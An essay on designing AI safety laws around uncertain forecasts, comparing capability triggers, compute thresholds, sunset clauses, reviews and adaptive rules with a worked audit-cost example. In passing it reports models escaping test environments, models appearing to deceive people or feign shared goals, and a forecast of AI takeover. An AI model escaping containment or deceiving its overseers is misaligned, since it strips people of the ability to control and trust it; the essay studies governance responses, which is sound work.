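A test can miss some of a model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around it, so a law with a threshold between the two scores would have applied or not depending on the software.

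Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near. Anthropic's original policy had a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later conceded that it could not use its methods to predict with confidence how much margin remained. The problem is getting worse, at least for the abilities that matter to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

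A well-defined threshold is useless if the measurements are too rough to show whether it has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the factor as 1.97, calculated from the company's private figures. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of two. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards saying that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its later assessment of the company, read that assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. METR's range for the true pace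 ran from well below two to well above it, so no one could be sure that she was right.

A company can rewrite its own triggers. In early February 2026, the lower of Anthropic's research thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. On 10 February the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and the obligation, in the same rewrite that dropped its promise to stop even if others did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had revised the remaining research threshold again by August.

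Anthropic had a serious argument for the rewrite, which Karnofsky himself led, although the timing looks bad. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing a threshold under the old policy could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it had crossed one. Both researchers were unhappy at first about losing the commitment to pause, but came to think that openness was better than a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept.

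Consistent with this argument, once the consequences were mild, Anthropic declared its threshold met without waiting for conclusive evidence. Twenty days later, it delayed training its next model and stopped releasing advanced models to the general public, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy had not committed it to either step. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that it is harder for a company to be both strict about the safeguards and honest about the threshold than to be only one or the other. A government can avoid this conflict by having someone who would not have to pay for the safeguards decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

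That person would need to see the evidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A member of the public who had only the published report would have been much less able to challenge that claim.

### Thresholds based on computing power

Legislators like thresholds based on computing power because a developer can calculate how much a model will need before training it, without having to test what the model can do. California's SB 53 and Biden's revoked executive order both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A forecast that misses its date doesn't directly change any of these thresholds, so the rules continue by default.

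Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, which makes a fixed threshold less useful over time. If the amount needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about 10²⁴ in 2026 and only about 4 × 10²² in 2029. A small company could then build it while staying far below the EU's threshold. Over the same years, large companies would be training much bigger models, so the threshold would also cover more and more models that were ordinary for their time.

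The capability standard in the AI Act changes as AI advances, because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones available. Its numerical threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it through a *delegated act*, a legal instrument for updating the details of a law without passing a new one. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Officials in either place could raise their threshold to spare harmless models if forecasts turn out to be too early, or lower it if small models became dangerous.

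A computing-power threshold is best used to decide which developers to test. Developers above it would have to let outsiders examine their models, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. A mistaken threshold would then waste some testing or miss some small developers, which is less serious than imposing the wrong safeguards.

### Expiry dates, reviews and adaptive rules

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Lawfare published a case for putting such clauses in AI laws, so that legislators would need evidence to renew a rule. It gives the example of the environmental impact statements that American agencies must write before approving large projects. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and a government audit found little information on the costs and benefits of the process, yet the requirement remains.

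Little is known about how sunset clauses work in practice. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that there were few empirical studies. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarised a more recent study of American states, which found the most consistent economic gains where whole agencies would close unless renewed. Clauses for individual rules helped only if legislators examined the rules and let them lapse unless they voted to keep them. These results do not show how often useful safety rules disappeared.

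Sunset clauses can fail in either direction. JOLT Digest warns that legislators may win over a bill's opponents by promising a careful review later, then make the temporary law permanent after a poor review or a change in the political mood. The ten-year American ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not vote to renew it, so its opponents did not need to win a repeal vote.

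The worst expiry date for an AI law is probably the date given in the forecast that motivated it. The law would lapse unless it was renewed, and supporters would have to seek that renewal just when the predicted event had visibly failed to happen. A law based on Christiano's takeover forecast would be hardest to defend if it expired in November 2029. An expiry date in 2032 would at least give legislators time to look at other evidence.

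A *planned review* requires someone to re-examine a law at a set time. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must report on the whole law by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The first report is due three months before Christiano's date and the second almost four years after it. If nobody acts on a report, the law stays in force. A review forces a decision only if the law specifies who must decide, by when, and what happens if they do not.

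*Adaptive regulation* goes further by building regular adjustment into the law. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam who advocates it, wants laws to require data collection on their effects and to set clear thresholds for revision, such as a number of reported incidents. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), he complains that the Commission decides how the Act should change and cannot keep up with the technology. For Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he scored eight recent EU laws on 14 measures of adaptability and found that they contain review clauses and delegated acts. But he argues that legislators cannot foresee abilities that emerge unexpectedly, and notes that the EU had to add its rules on general-purpose models when the Act was already half written.

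Under an adaptive law, a missed forecast date matters only if the data have also changed. This is sensible for frequent harms such as fraud but could be dangerous for rare catastrophes. If a law automatically relaxed its safeguards whenever recorded incidents fell, it would weaken effective safeguards because they had worked. Recorded incidents could also fall because companies had stopped reporting them.

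| Form of the measure | If nobody acts after a missed date | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Continues | Outlasts the reasons for it |
| Sunset clause | Ends on its expiry date | Ends while people still need it |
| Capability trigger | Continues, with no duties until a model has the ability | The test misses the ability |
| Computing threshold | Continues | The number goes out of date |
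| Planned review | Someone must at least report, and the measure usually continues | Nobody acts on the report |
| Adaptive rule | Continues unless the data call for a change | The data mislead |

### One audit duty written three ways

Suppose forecasters expect AI to be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2029, and a parliament decides that outsiders should audit the companies building it. The parliament could write this requirement in three ways.

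- *Expiry:* audits start in January 2028 and end in December 2029 unless parliament renews them.
- *Trigger:* audits start when a model passes an official test of the predicted ability.
- *Review:* audits start in January 2028. Every two years from the end of 2029, a regulator can halve them or restore them, and they continue unchanged if it does nothing.

The table shows costs over the ten years to the end of 2037. A year of full audits costs 1. Once the predicted system exists, each year without audits adds an expected loss of 5. Half audits cost half as much and prevent half the loss. The system arrives at the start of 2029, the start of 2034, or never.

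| Version of the duty | Early arrival | Late arrival | No arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry, not renewed | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| Trigger, test works | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Trigger, test misses the ability for two years | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Review, regulator acts in time | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Review, regulator restores audits two years late | 10 | 12 | 6 |

If the new system arrived early, the total for the expiry version would probably be lower than 42, because parliament could see the system and renew the audits, which would bring the total down to 10. If it arrived late, parliament would vote at the end of 2029 without having seen such a system. The audits would probably lapse, and the companies would have no auditors when the system appeared four years later, unless parliament passed a new law in time.

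If the test works, the trigger has the lowest loss in every case. If the system comes early, the review is better once the chance of a two-year failure in the test exceeds one in eight. That threshold would fall to about 1% if a year without audits added a loss of 50. If the system never arrives, the trigger always has the lower loss, because under the review the regulator keeps paying for half audits of a danger that does not exist.

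All these figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of testing. Still, they suggest combining the last two versions. Light audits could start at once, a trigger could make them strict, and regular reviews could correct the test. One review could fall on the forecast date. If the predicted risk had not arrived by then, reviewers would count that as evidence, but the measures would not end automatically.

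### When a measure should end

In the table's last column, every audit is a waste, so the best law requires none. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will want safety measures to end soon after a missed forecast date, and may be right.

In June 2025 a writer who uses the name Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He accepted that the danger could be real but suspected that some of the fear came from private distress, which would make doom always seem close. He also thought that two decades of trying to frighten people into action had produced exhaustion, some dishonest behaviour and no clear success. He therefore proposed choosing in advance a date to stop and reconsider. If the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people should turn from doom to their own emotional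 health and to a hopeful vision of the future.

One reader objected that 2028 was too soon. Most people the reader knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so about 80% of recorded predictions would still be unresolved then. Another pointed out that a late arrival is almost no evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. A third thought Valentine had the order backwards, since people should rest while the danger is distant and work hardest as it approaches.

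Valentine answered that his critics had missed his question. He wanted to know what people would see by 2028 if distress was distorting their judgement, and he worried that waiting another decade to find out would mean years of needless suffering and wasted talent. His worry is fair, because a community that always moves its deadline can never discover that it was wrong. But his condition was too vague to show whether distress was distorting judgement, and he admitted that he could not define it precisely. After the exchange, one critic believed that Valentine no longer supported the 2028 policy.

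Other readers suggested watching for a slowdown in purchases of computing power, which is easier to check. Companies have been buying computing power much faster than they can sustain, and several readers expected this growth to slow between about 2027 and 2030. If AI still could not do what forecasters feared after the slowdown, that would be a much better reason to expect a long wait than the passage of time alone. One reader proposed watching whether companies begin to build training systems that use five gigawatts of electricity.

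Valentine's condition already looks unlikely to hold. Since he wrote, models have escaped from test environments, and METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

### Plans for early and late arrival

Mowshowitz's rule that a plan must work whether or not 2027 is decisive applies to a law's form as well as its purpose. He considers it unlikely but realistic that people will lose control of the future during 2027. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in the date. For example, ten doublings take 40 months at four months each and 55 months at five and a half, so forecasters who disagree only slightly about the pace can be more than a year apart on the date.

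An audit law that expires in 2029 fails Mowshowitz's rule if the system comes late, and a law whose inspectors will not be ready until 2031 fails it if the system comes early. The combined law in the example does better, provided that the testers and auditors start work before the ability appears. Even that law is not enough for the most extreme case, in which developers build superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan that would make this likely to go well.

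### Dropping a rule too soon or too late

Keeping a mistaken rule costs money every year, delays useful products, keeps skilled inspectors away from real dangers and can protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. Dropping a rule that people still need may do no harm for years and then contribute to a catastrophe. Either mistake can do permanent harm, since patients may die while a pause delays a medicine. The common argument for keeping a rule, that people can repeal it later but cannot undo a catastrophe, is therefore too simple for burdensome measures.

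A government deciding whether to drop a measure should consider how long it would take to restore. Suppose the measure costs $1 million a year, the danger it guards against has a 10% chance of appearing each year, and each unprotected year after that costs $5 million. If the measure would take three years to rebuild, dropping it has an expected loss of 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million a year, so keeping it is cheaper. If rebuilding takes only one year, the expected loss is $0.5 million a year and the government should drop it. By this reasoning, when a predicted danger doesn't arrive on time, a government should wait longer before dropping a trained inspectorate than before dropping a ban that companies could start obeying within a week.

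People will agree more easily on the conditions for dropping a rule before they know how events will turn out. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated expects to meet the conditions soon, while a researcher who thinks the danger is real expects the company to fail. Once a forecast date has passed without the predicted event, each side knows which conditions would favour it, so they will argue about the conditions as well as the evidence. Setting the conditions early also makes it harder for supporters of an obsolete rule to keep finding new reasons for it.

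The same applies to conditions for making a rule stricter. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that a cautious person in 2020 might have written a commitment to pause AI development if models appear to deceive people or pretend to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and the post argues that companies should act as though they had made that commitment. The argument is vulnerable to hindsight, because its author chose the conditions after seeing which ones had come true. It would be much stronger if someone had written them down in 2020.

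Direct evidence of low risk would be a better condition for relaxing the audits than "no catastrophe by 2029", because the audits themselves might have prevented a catastrophe (the preparedness paradox). Biologists required such evidence before they relaxed the recombinant DNA guidelines. For AI, the regulator could, for instance, halve the audits if outside testers found at two reviews in a row that AI was no longer speeding up AI research, and that models had stayed inside their test environments when the testers gave them opportunities to leave. It would restore the full audits if either result changed.
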